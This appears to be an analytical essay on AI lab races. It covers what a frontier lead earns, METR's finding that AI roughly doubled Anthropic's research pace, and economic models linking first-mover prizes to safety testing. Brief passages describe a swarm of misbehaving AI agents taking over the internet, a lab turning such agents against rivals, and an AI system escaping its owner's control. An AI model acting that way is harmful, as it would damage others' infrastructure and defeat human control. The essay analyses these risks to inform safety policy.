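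A lead also earns more as the business grows. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing bill by about $7 billion, or $2.3 billion a month. Sacra warns that this surplus isn't gross profit, because the bill covers more than serving customers. It is still a useful rough figure. Anthropic held Epoch's record for about three months that summer. If a quarter of its surplus in those months depended on holding the record, the lead earned about $1.7 billion, or a third of what OpenAI had spent on research in the run-up to GPT-5.

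A smaller sum matters for safety testing, because by the time testers have a finished model, the lab has already spent the development money and can't get it back by hurrying. The lab should compare the value of more testing with what it would earn in the days it gives up. Fable 5.2 was alone at the top for about eight days, and Anthropic's surplus over eight days is around $600 million. If Anthropic had tested for eight days longer and lost its whole spell as sole leader, it would have given up 25 percent of that surplus, or $150 million, which is less than 1 percent of a quarter's revenue on these assumptions.

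That estimate leaves out any extra money a lead helps a lab raise from investors, which could be worth more than the sales. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. A lab that believes leading briefly would noticeably improve its next fundraising has much more reason to hurry than it would for the sales alone.

### How much of the revenue the lead explains

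Anthropic's revenue did not follow its position on Epoch's index. Its revenue grew fastest that year in the second quarter, when OpenAI held the record score until June 9. In the third quarter, Anthropic held the record until early September, and its revenue growth slowed sharply. Ramp's data show the same pattern, with Anthropic passing OpenAI among business customers while OpenAI's models scored higher, and OpenAI beginning to catch up after Anthropic took the record.

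One explanation is that companies take time to test a model and approve a budget, so sales in one quarter may reflect the previous quarter's models. But Anthropic didn't hold the record in the first quarter either.

A better explanation is that Anthropic led in something the index measures poorly. Businesses were mostly buying help with software, and programmers may have preferred Claude Code even when another company's model was better on average. That lead could have caused much of the growth. It would still be a lead in quality rather than a reward for being first, because GitHub had been selling programmers its AI assistant Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, since 2022, well before Claude Code existed.

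The market was also growing so fast that a lab could prosper without leading. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put corporate spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the figure a year earlier. If a market quadruples, a company that loses half its share still doubles its sales. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and stands to gain from high estimates, but both labs' revenue rose steeply.

A lead can therefore be worth billions of dollars without being decisive. OpenAI lost first place among business customers and still brought in $10 billion in revenue in a quarter, more than half of it from businesses.

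Slower growth would make each customer harder to replace. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending on AI among Ramp's customers rose by 1.65 percent in October, whereas a market that quadruples in a year grows by about 12 percent a month. At October's rate, spending would grow by about 22 percent a year. One month in one sample is weak evidence, but if growth settles at that pace, labs will have to take business from each other to keep growing as their investors expect, and being a few weeks ahead could become more valuable than it was in 2026.

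## Whether AI that speeds up AI research would make a lead permanent

All of those leads date from a period when people did most of the research. A lab could sell the best model, but the model did little to help the lab build the next one. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. When they revised the paper 14 months later as *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

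That history may be a poor guide if AI does much of a lab's research, because the best model would then help its owner build a better one, and the lead could compound. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptical essay, describes belief in such a "fast takeoff" as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

But if research speeds up equally at every frontier lab, none of them gains on the others, so the speedup doesn't by itself make a lead permanent.

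### How the feedback loop works

*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) analyses three main inputs to an AI model: computing power, data and talent. A lab with money can order more chips, but good researchers are scarce and labs are running out of high-quality public text. AI makes it easier to replace one input with another. Labs can already use computing power in place of some data by having models generate training data. If a model could do research, a lab could also use computing power in place of talent by running more copies of the model instead of hiring.

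In this loop, a lab gives some of its research to its best model, which speeds up the research and lets the lab find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a better model, which can take over more of the research. Meanwhile, the lab sells the better model and spends the revenue on more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this part of the loop a flywheel.

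Researchers often measure the result as effective compute, which combines gains from chips with gains from methods. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, defines it as how much more computing power a lab would have needed to match a new model with the old methods. If a lab doubles its computing power and finds methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

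Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help researchers would need for a lab's overall progress to double. Suppose growth in training compute normally supplies a share *c* of progress and better methods supply the rest. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2-c}{1-c}$$

That is 2.5 if *c* is a third and 3 if it is a half, which matches Cotra's range. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

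$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

A lab then needs nine times as much labour to triple its speed of progress with the same chips. It also needs more labour each month to keep up that pace, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Cotra roughly guesses that AI must already be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve, but people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

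A lab gains much less from AI that speeds up AI research if one part of the work can't go faster. Thomas Kwa, who is also at METR, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only by a limited amount. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would at most double their output.

### What it would take to shut rivals out

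The loop shuts rivals out only if each improvement helps enough with the next one. Let *A* be a lab's capability, *k* a constant, and *p* a measure of how strongly capability feeds back into research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{p}$$

If *p* is below 1, a follower that stays three months behind gradually closes the gap in relative terms. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the relative gap stays the same. The leader pulls away only if *p* is above 1, which makes growth faster than exponential. Arbel and Tokson write that self-improvement would have to bring exponential growth to create a lasting advantage, but by this arithmetic exponential growth would only maintain a relative lead.

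The leader also has to keep its results secret. Anthropic removed passages that it said "could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's published assessment. That suggests Anthropic knows things its rivals don't and expects them to catch up faster if they find out.

Automated research could make secrets easier to keep, because a lab that needs fewer people for its most important experiments has fewer who can take the results to a competitor. But if the lab's best researcher is an AI model, a thief who copies the model's file gets the equivalent of the whole research staff, though he still needs chips to run it.

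Computing power is the third requirement, and the leader may not have the most. By Cotra's formula, a lab whose AI multiplies its labour by six makes as much progress as a lab whose AI multiplies its labour by twelve, if the first lab has twice as many chips for experiments. A rich follower can therefore make up for a weaker model by buying more chips. In a working paper, Korinek and Vipra expected access to computing power to remain a bottleneck, and cited an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024. A leader that secured most of the supply would have a much better chance of keeping its lead than one that had only the best model.

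### A three-month lag during fast growth

A simple calculation shows how a constant lag can become a large gap. Suppose a leader's capability after *t* months is

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1 - t/24}$$

This is what the growth equation gives when *p* is 2. A rival follows exactly the same path three months later. (The formula and the figures are the author's arithmetic and describe no real lab.)

| Month | Leader | Rival | Leader divided by rival |
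|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 23 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

The rival is never more than three months behind, but the leader goes from 25 percent better to four times as good. At month 24 the formula gives an infinite number, so in reality something would have to slow the growth before then. If both labs hit a ceiling at a capability level of 24, the rival would reach it at month 26 and the lead would be gone.

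A ratio of four may also matter less than it seems. If *A* stands for effective compute and the relationship OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 still holds, quadrupling *A* lowers a model's error by only about 7 percent, though that reduction could still matter a lot for long tasks.

To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those few months to do something its rival couldn't later undo. It could sign up customers who find it hard to leave, but rivals would soon have equally good models to offer them. It could patent discoveries, which would protect particular products for many years but wouldn't stop anyone from building AI. It could also outbid rivals for chips, because it would get more out of each one. However, labs reserve much of their computing power years ahead, new chip factories take years to build, and Google designs its own chips.

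The quickest way to make a lead permanent would be to attack the other labs. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He was describing an accident, but a lab that controlled such a swarm could in principle use it to cripple its competitors' research. That would be a serious crime, and the government would probably intervene. A lead of a few months in this capability is much more dangerous if the lab is willing to break the law than if it only wants to sell software.

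The calculation also shows why someone who believes in the loop would be reluctant to delay. At month 12, a leader that stops for a month of testing has about 8 percent less capability than it would have had. At month 23, the same pause leaves it with half the capability it would have had. The leader stays ahead of its rival in both cases, but testing seems to set it back most when its systems are most powerful.

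### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

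METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August 12, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

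Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Many of the tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

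In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes internal models. From the public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Outsiders who compare released models could therefore miss a growing lead.

METR guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs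 of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe. The check could have shown directly whether safety work was getting a smaller share of computing power as research sped up.

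Still, there are good reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR took no money from Anthropic, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. The result also seems to have surprised METR's people. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had also expected less, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

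Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research changed over the autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

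Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra explains that either observing or expecting such progress is enough to meet it. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said it was not relying on its observations of current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, made by a company about to sell shares, and is weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

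METR's measurements also compare Anthropic with its own past, so they can't show that it is pulling away from OpenAI or Google, which a permanent lead depends on.

### What Google DeepMind has said

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

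The following month the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He didn't claim that the process runs without people.

The two accounts may be compatible. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress if the people it frees are waiting for experiments to finish. Or the lab may have sped up after it wrote the report. Google's release of its four Gemini 4 models within five weeks doesn't show that capability was growing faster, because the models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would show which explanation is right, and he had a product to promote.

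If the October report was right, Google was improving at its old pace while Anthropic had doubled its own. Anthropic should then pull away from Google within a year or so, unless Google keeps making up the difference with chips.

### Why the loop might slow down or spread

Research usually gets harder as it goes on, and Cotra's calculation already allows for this. Even keeping Anthropic's research at double speed would require AI to help its researchers more every month. If the models' usefulness for research stopped growing, progress would fall back towards its old rate. Progress also depends on having chips to run experiments. By the same formula, a hundred times as much labour with the same number of chips produces only ten times the progress.

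More chips require more money and electricity. Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on computing power for leading AI systems had roughly tripled each year for about 15 years, and noted that no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever. They added that the economy might grow faster if AI could do a large share of human work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is important evidence against the sceptics, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and power stations can take more than a year to build.

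The financial part of the loop, in which faster revenue growth would let one lab buy far more chips than another, has weakened since Todd wrote about it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep that up. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent, or about 4.4-fold at an annual rate. That is still very fast, but much closer to OpenAI's old rate.

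The strongest reason to doubt a permanent lead is that rivals are also starting to use AI to speed up their research. Amodei himself wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting "across the industry". Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless the returns are extreme. A follower can use an open-weight model that is two to six months behind the frontier, or pay for a leader's model where the terms allow it, instead of building its own automated researcher. Leaders sell the same models that speed up their own research because they need the revenue to pay for chips.

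A leader could break that link by keeping its best models to itself. It would give up sales, but its rivals would have to do their research with weaker tools. Faster research would also put followers that depend on copying further behind. If a rival takes four months to work out how a new model was made, and the leader is now moving twice as fast, the leader will make eight months of progress at the old pace in that time. Rivals that make their own discoveries, as the leading American labs mostly do, don't have this problem.

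### What to watch for

The most useful measurement would be the lag between labs in months, with internal models included. If using AI to speed up AI research favours whichever lab did it first, the lag should grow as AI takes over more of the research. It should stay about the same if the labs are all speeding up together, even while the gap in capability widens. Benchmark points can be misleading here, because if every lab moves twice as fast, a five-point gap on Epoch's index corresponds to a lag of about two months instead of about four.

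Nobody outside the labs can measure the true lag today, because METR's detailed data cover only one company. In September Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, which Amodei wants every frontier lab to do. If other labs did the same, the evaluators could compare unreleased models directly.

It will also matter whether research keeps accelerating or settles at a new speed. In the calculation with the 24-month formula, the growth rate doubles after 12 months, again by month 18 and again by month 21. If Anthropic followed a path like that and first reached twice its old speed in October 2026, it would reach four times by about April 2027. Cotra likewise argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic is still at about twice its old speed next autumn, the diminishing returns will have been strong enough to prevent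 such compounding so far.

One lab may soon have the most computing power while another has the best models, which would provide another test of whether automated research makes a lead permanent. If a lab with more computing power but weaker internal models overtakes the leader, automated research is not the deciding factor. If the leader pulls away from richer rivals after it stops selling its best model, and they don't recover when they automate their own research, the case for a permanent lead will be much stronger.

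## What economic models say happens when the prize for being first shrinks

It may take years to find out whether automated research makes a lead permanent, and labs have to decide how long to test in the meantime. Economic models can show how a lab that wants profit and survival would respond if it expected to gain less from being first. In most of these models the lab takes more care, but how much more varies a great deal, and under some plausible assumptions the lab doesn't respond at all.

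### Sharing the prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Enmity, *e*, again sets the payoffs. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely.

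Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth a little under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as *es* is no more than Δ, and the leader chooses the highest safety that keeps it there. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates the result as

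$$s_{\text{top}} = \begin{cases} \Delta/e & \text{if } \Delta < e \\ 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge e \end{cases}$$

Δ is the leader's lead divided by the time full precautions would take. If full precautions would take eight months and the leader is two months ahead, Δ is 0.25. When a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader is only 25 percent safe. If *e* falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 50 percent. At 0.25, the leader can take full precautions, because the remaining prize is too small for the runner-up to risk a disaster over.

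These percentages are too extreme to be forecasts, because the model makes disaster certain if the winner takes no precautions. A more useful result, also found in Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping, is that safety depends on the gap between the value of winning and the value of losing. Lowering the value of AI as a whole has no effect on safety if that gap stays the same.

The Windfall Clause is a proposal to narrow the gap on purpose. Labs would promise in advance to give a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, the enmity that matters for safety shrinks by the factor

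$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau\,e_{wc}}$$

Here *e*<sub>wc</sub> measures how little the teams care about the causes. It is 0 if they value donated money as much as money they keep, and 1 if they think donated money is wasted. If every team has promised half the prize, the leader that was 25 percent safe becomes 50 percent safe when the teams fully value the donations, and 40 percent safe when *e*<sub>wc</sub> is 0.4. It stays at 25 percent when they think the money is wasted, because winning is still the only outcome they want.

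A leader can gain by promising to give away most of what it wins. With *e*<sub>wc</sub> at 0.4, a promise to donate five-sixths of the prize lets this leader be completely safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The leader gains because it is certain to get the smaller prize, whereas it would probably have destroyed the full one. The model also implies that firms gain more from such a promise as the race becomes more dangerous.

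But the promise has to be believable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests making it take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up its winnings while the others keep theirs. Enforcing the promise is harder, because a company that had just won control of a transformative technology might be able to obstruct the courts. If its rivals expect that, they will race as if nobody had promised anything.

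### Releasing early or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study whether labs release each finished AI model at once or test it first. Their economic model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns 1 in each period that the firm has the market to itself. If the product is unsafe, it causes a disaster, and the firm pays *L* in liability and leaves the market. When both firms are selling, they share the profits and the liability.

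A firm that waits spends the first period testing. In the simplest version of the model, the test is perfect, so the firm releases its product in the second period only if it is safe. If its rival released a safe product early, the rival keeps a share *k* of the market and the latecomer gets the rest. Being first gives a firm no advantage when *k* is one half and the whole market when *k* is 1.

For a firm alone in the market, releasing an untested product loses money on average in the first period. The expected loss is

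$$|E_s| = \lambda L - (1-\lambda)$$

Against this, the firm may gain a larger share of the market later:

$$E_p = \delta\,(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. ρ describes how closely the two products' risks move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The terms in λ and ρ multiply to give the probability that both products are safe, which is the only case in which the firms end up competing and the early one benefits from its head start.

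If *E<sub>p</sub>* is larger than |*E<sub>s</sub>*|, each firm does better to rush whatever the other does. If *E<sub>p</sub>* is less than half of |*E<sub>s</sub>*|, each does better to wait whatever the other does. Between those limits, each firm does better to do the same as its rival, because two firms that both release early split the expected loss, so each loses less than it would by rushing alone.

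If λ is 0.2, *L* is 5, δ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.2 and the expected gain is 0.72 × (*k* − 0.5). The firms rush if *k* is above 0.78 and wait if it is below 0.64. Between 0.64 and 0.78, they may do either. The table shows one firm's expected profit in billions of dollars, for a market that earns $10 billion a period and a disaster that costs $50 billion.

| Share the early firm keeps (*k*) | Both wait | Only this firm rushes | Only its rival rushes | Both rush |
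|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.70 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.60 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Both firms earn more if both wait than if both rush, whatever *k* is. When *k* is 0.85, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 0.70, each firm prefers to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes. Choi and colleagues attribute a rush in this middle range to fear of missing out.

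Firms that build their products in similar ways are more likely to rush, because if one product is safe the other probably is too, and the firms will then have to compete. The effect is small in this example. The firms are certain to rush when *k* is above 0.78, and if their risks were independent, that threshold would be 0.81.

The firms' estimate of the danger matters far more than the size of the prize. If they put λ at 25 percent instead of 20, both will wait even at a *k* of 0.85. Above about 27 percent, they will wait even if the first firm would take the whole market. Below about 17 percent, an early release makes money on average, so they will release early even if being first brings no advantage. The size of the prize can therefore change their decision only if they put the danger between about 17 and 27 percent. If a disaster cost them ten times as much, that range would be about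 2 to 4 percent. An executive who is sure that the product is safe will not test it for longer after learning that leads are short.

Real tests also miss some problems, so a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's, and each may wait for the other to release first. Choi and colleagues find that a smaller first-mover advantage can then make firms release later than would be best for their joint profit. This delay is more a problem for shareholders than for safety. If a disaster would harm society enough and the model's two periods count equally, the best outcome in the model is for neither firm to release early.

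### When firms are wrong about the prize

Choi and colleagues assume that both firms know *k*. Their model can easily be extended to firms that are wrong about *k*, because a firm acts on the share it expects rather than the share it will get. The cases below are not in their paper, but all use the figures in the table.

Suppose two firms both rush because they believe that an early entrant keeps 85 percent of the market. If they learn that the true figure is 60 percent, both stop rushing. Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust its rival or know that its rival has learned the same thing.

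If they learn instead that the figure is 70 percent, they may go on rushing. A firm will wait only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to wait too. The probability it needs is

$$\frac{2E_p}{|E_s|}-1$$

which comes to 44 percent. It would be 80 percent at a *k* of 0.75 and only 8 percent at 0.65. A partial correction is therefore useful even when it doesn't stop the rush by itself, because it reduces how much the firms have to trust each other. But two companies that have rushed every release for years may not trust each other even that much.

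Suppose that only one firm learns that the figure is 70 percent, while its rival still believes it is 85 percent. The rival will rush whatever happens. The better-informed firm expects $3.4 billion if it rushes too and $3.0 billion if it waits, so it still rushes, as it did before it learned the true figure. Both firms will also rush if each learns the truth privately and assumes that the other hasn't.

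If the better-informed firm learns that the figure is 60 percent, it waits, because it expects $3.7 billion from waiting and $3.4 billion from rushing. The chance that at least one unsafe product reaches the public then falls from 28 to 20 percent, but the expected harm is the same as when both firms rushed. This is because the model makes the harm from an unsafe product proportional to its market share, and the rival now has the whole market in the first period.

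That last result is reasonable for a fault that injures a product's own users. But if the danger is that one criminal uses a model to build a weapon, or that one system escapes its owner's control, the number of unsafe systems matters more than the number of customers. A single cautious firm would then do more good than the model implies.

### How much of the risk comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a long stretch of development rather than a single release, from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Five percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so a lab that moves more slowly knows more about safety when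 it reaches each new level of capability.

A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on how much earlier it arrives than its rivals. In the main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals would therefore win only 55 percent of the time, which is far from winner-take-all. The paper reports what happens when a head start matters more or less than this, and when a common rule sets every lab's research spending to maximize their joint payoff.

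| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as strong | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Main scenario | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as strong | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If labs acted on a belief that the contest was twice as strong as it was, correcting that belief would have the same effect as halving the contest's strength. The risk would fall by about a third, from 75 to 49 percent. If they had thought the contest was four times as strong as it was, the risk would have been little different from 75 percent, because labs that overestimate it twofold already spend so much on research that they have little room to go faster.

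The labs respond strongly because of how they weigh a month of delay. A lab will accept another month only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier profits. κ is the strength of the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent and the paper's other figures, the contest accounts for 7.5 of the threshold's roughly 8.3 percentage points. Without the contest, the labs would accept a month of delay for a tenth as much safety.

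The remaining difference between racing and the common rule comes from shared hazard, and the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to anything it gains from speed, including the prize. The contest therefore explains 91 percent of the extra risk if the calculation removes the contest first, but 39 percent if it removes shared hazard first. The paper reports the average of the two, 65 percent, and its figure of 44 percent for a less dangerous race is calculated the same way.

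The paper assumes that racing labs would finish in 18 months while spending half of their computing power on capability research. It then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value would make profit-seeking labs choose that pace, so its results don't measure how much real labs care about winning. The contest explains so much because labs in the model would need a powerful reason to move that fast despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the prize is the only one strong enough. The same result could also come from either a large prize that depends weakly on speed or a smaller one that depends on it strongly.

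Real labs may hurry simply because their leaders think the danger is much lower. When the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs in the model spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a prize. Surveys cited in the paper put AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not specifically about development at full speed, which should be more dangerous than average, so they may not be directly comparable to the 12 percent threshold. But someone who accepts them can't assume that labs go fast because of the prize. In Choi and colleagues' example, too, firms that think the danger is low release early even when arriving first brings no advantage.

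More safety work only partly substitutes for a smaller prize. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. If all the labs followed a common rule on research spending, the same safety work would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

Labs could also shrink the prize by sharing their research. If every lab immediately published each advance in capability, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest public support for open-weight models to reduce the first-mover advantage. But a lab can release an open-weight model and keep its methods secret. The best open-weight models also come out months behind the leaders, so the leaders still have a head start. Neither economic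 model includes the risk that criminals will misuse what the labs share.

### Why close rivals may still take risks

If being first is worth little because rivals catch up quickly, the labs are also close together, which can make them less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead (Δ) divided by how much winning matters to it (*e*), so halving both leaves safety unchanged. Suppose the leader that was two months ahead and 25 percent safe discovers that winning matters half as much as it thought, and that its lead is only one month. It will still be 25 percent safe.

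Evidence that leads are short therefore has two opposite effects. It should persuade a lab that winning brings less, but it also shows that a small delay could lose the lab first place. After Fable 5.2 spent eight days alone at the top, an executive could conclude that such a short lead is hardly worth having, or that releasing the model nine days later would have meant missing the lead.

Having more competitors can increase the danger in the same way, because the gap between the best two is usually smaller. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. Suppose capabilities vary by up to twice as much as complete safety would set a team back, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the risk is 42 percent, and halving *e* reduces it to 23 percent. With five teams and the halved *e*, the risk is 45 percent, so the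 three extra teams more than cancel the benefit of the smaller prize. The two changes may well occur together, since one would expect the prize to be small in a market with five strong competitors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise finds a 53 percent risk with two racing labs and 75 percent with three, if the prize stays the same size. These results don't show that a monopoly would be safest in reality. A single lab would face less pressure to hurry, but customers and worried employees would have no competitor to move to.

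A close race is sometimes less dangerous than an uneven one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can either deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is weak, that state doesn't deploy the technology until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it deploys the technology while still behind, hoping to get ahead, and the danger falls once it catches up.

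Labs are probably closer to the moderately hostile case. OpenAI's leaders would presumably prefer a safe success by Google to a catastrophe that ruined both companies, which suggests that catching up makes rivals take more risks. A lab that expected to go bankrupt unless it regained the lead might behave more like the desperate state, because it would have little to lose.

### How luck and information change the race

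In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny difference in speed can decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write about two states developing a military technology, but the mathematics applies equally well to two firms. If *d* is how far one competitor's performance exceeds the other's, after subtracting what each gives up for safety, its chance of winning is

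$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-md}}$$

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) The number *m* measures how much performance determines who wins. When *m* is zero the outcome is a coin toss, and when *m* is very large the better performer almost always wins. When *m* is 6, a competitor that gives up a tenth of complete safety to pull ahead of an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent. When *m* is 1, the same cut in safety raises it to only 52 percent, so the competitor has little reason to take the risk.

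A race can therefore become safer even if the prize stays enormous, as long as a small advantage in speed has little effect on who wins it. Many of the reasons to think AI leads fade are also reasons to think small speed advantages have little effect. If customers can switch to a better model when one appears, or a rival can copy a method within months, releasing three weeks early has little influence on which company is largest in ten years.

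Whether competitors should know each other's capabilities also depends on how decisive the race is. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. Companies that test their models every day can hardly avoid knowing their own capabilities, so the more practical comparison is between labs that know only their own and labs that also know their rivals'.

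Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing this information has two opposite effects. Competitors that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut precautions, because the leader's position is fairly secure and the follower has little chance of winning. Those that discover they are close may cut their precautions sharply. In the paper's main example, openness is safer than secrecy only when *m* is below 6. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting precautions, so the calming effect is the stronger of the two. The threshold of 6 is specific to that example, which assumes very hostile competitors, and nobody has measured *m* for AI.

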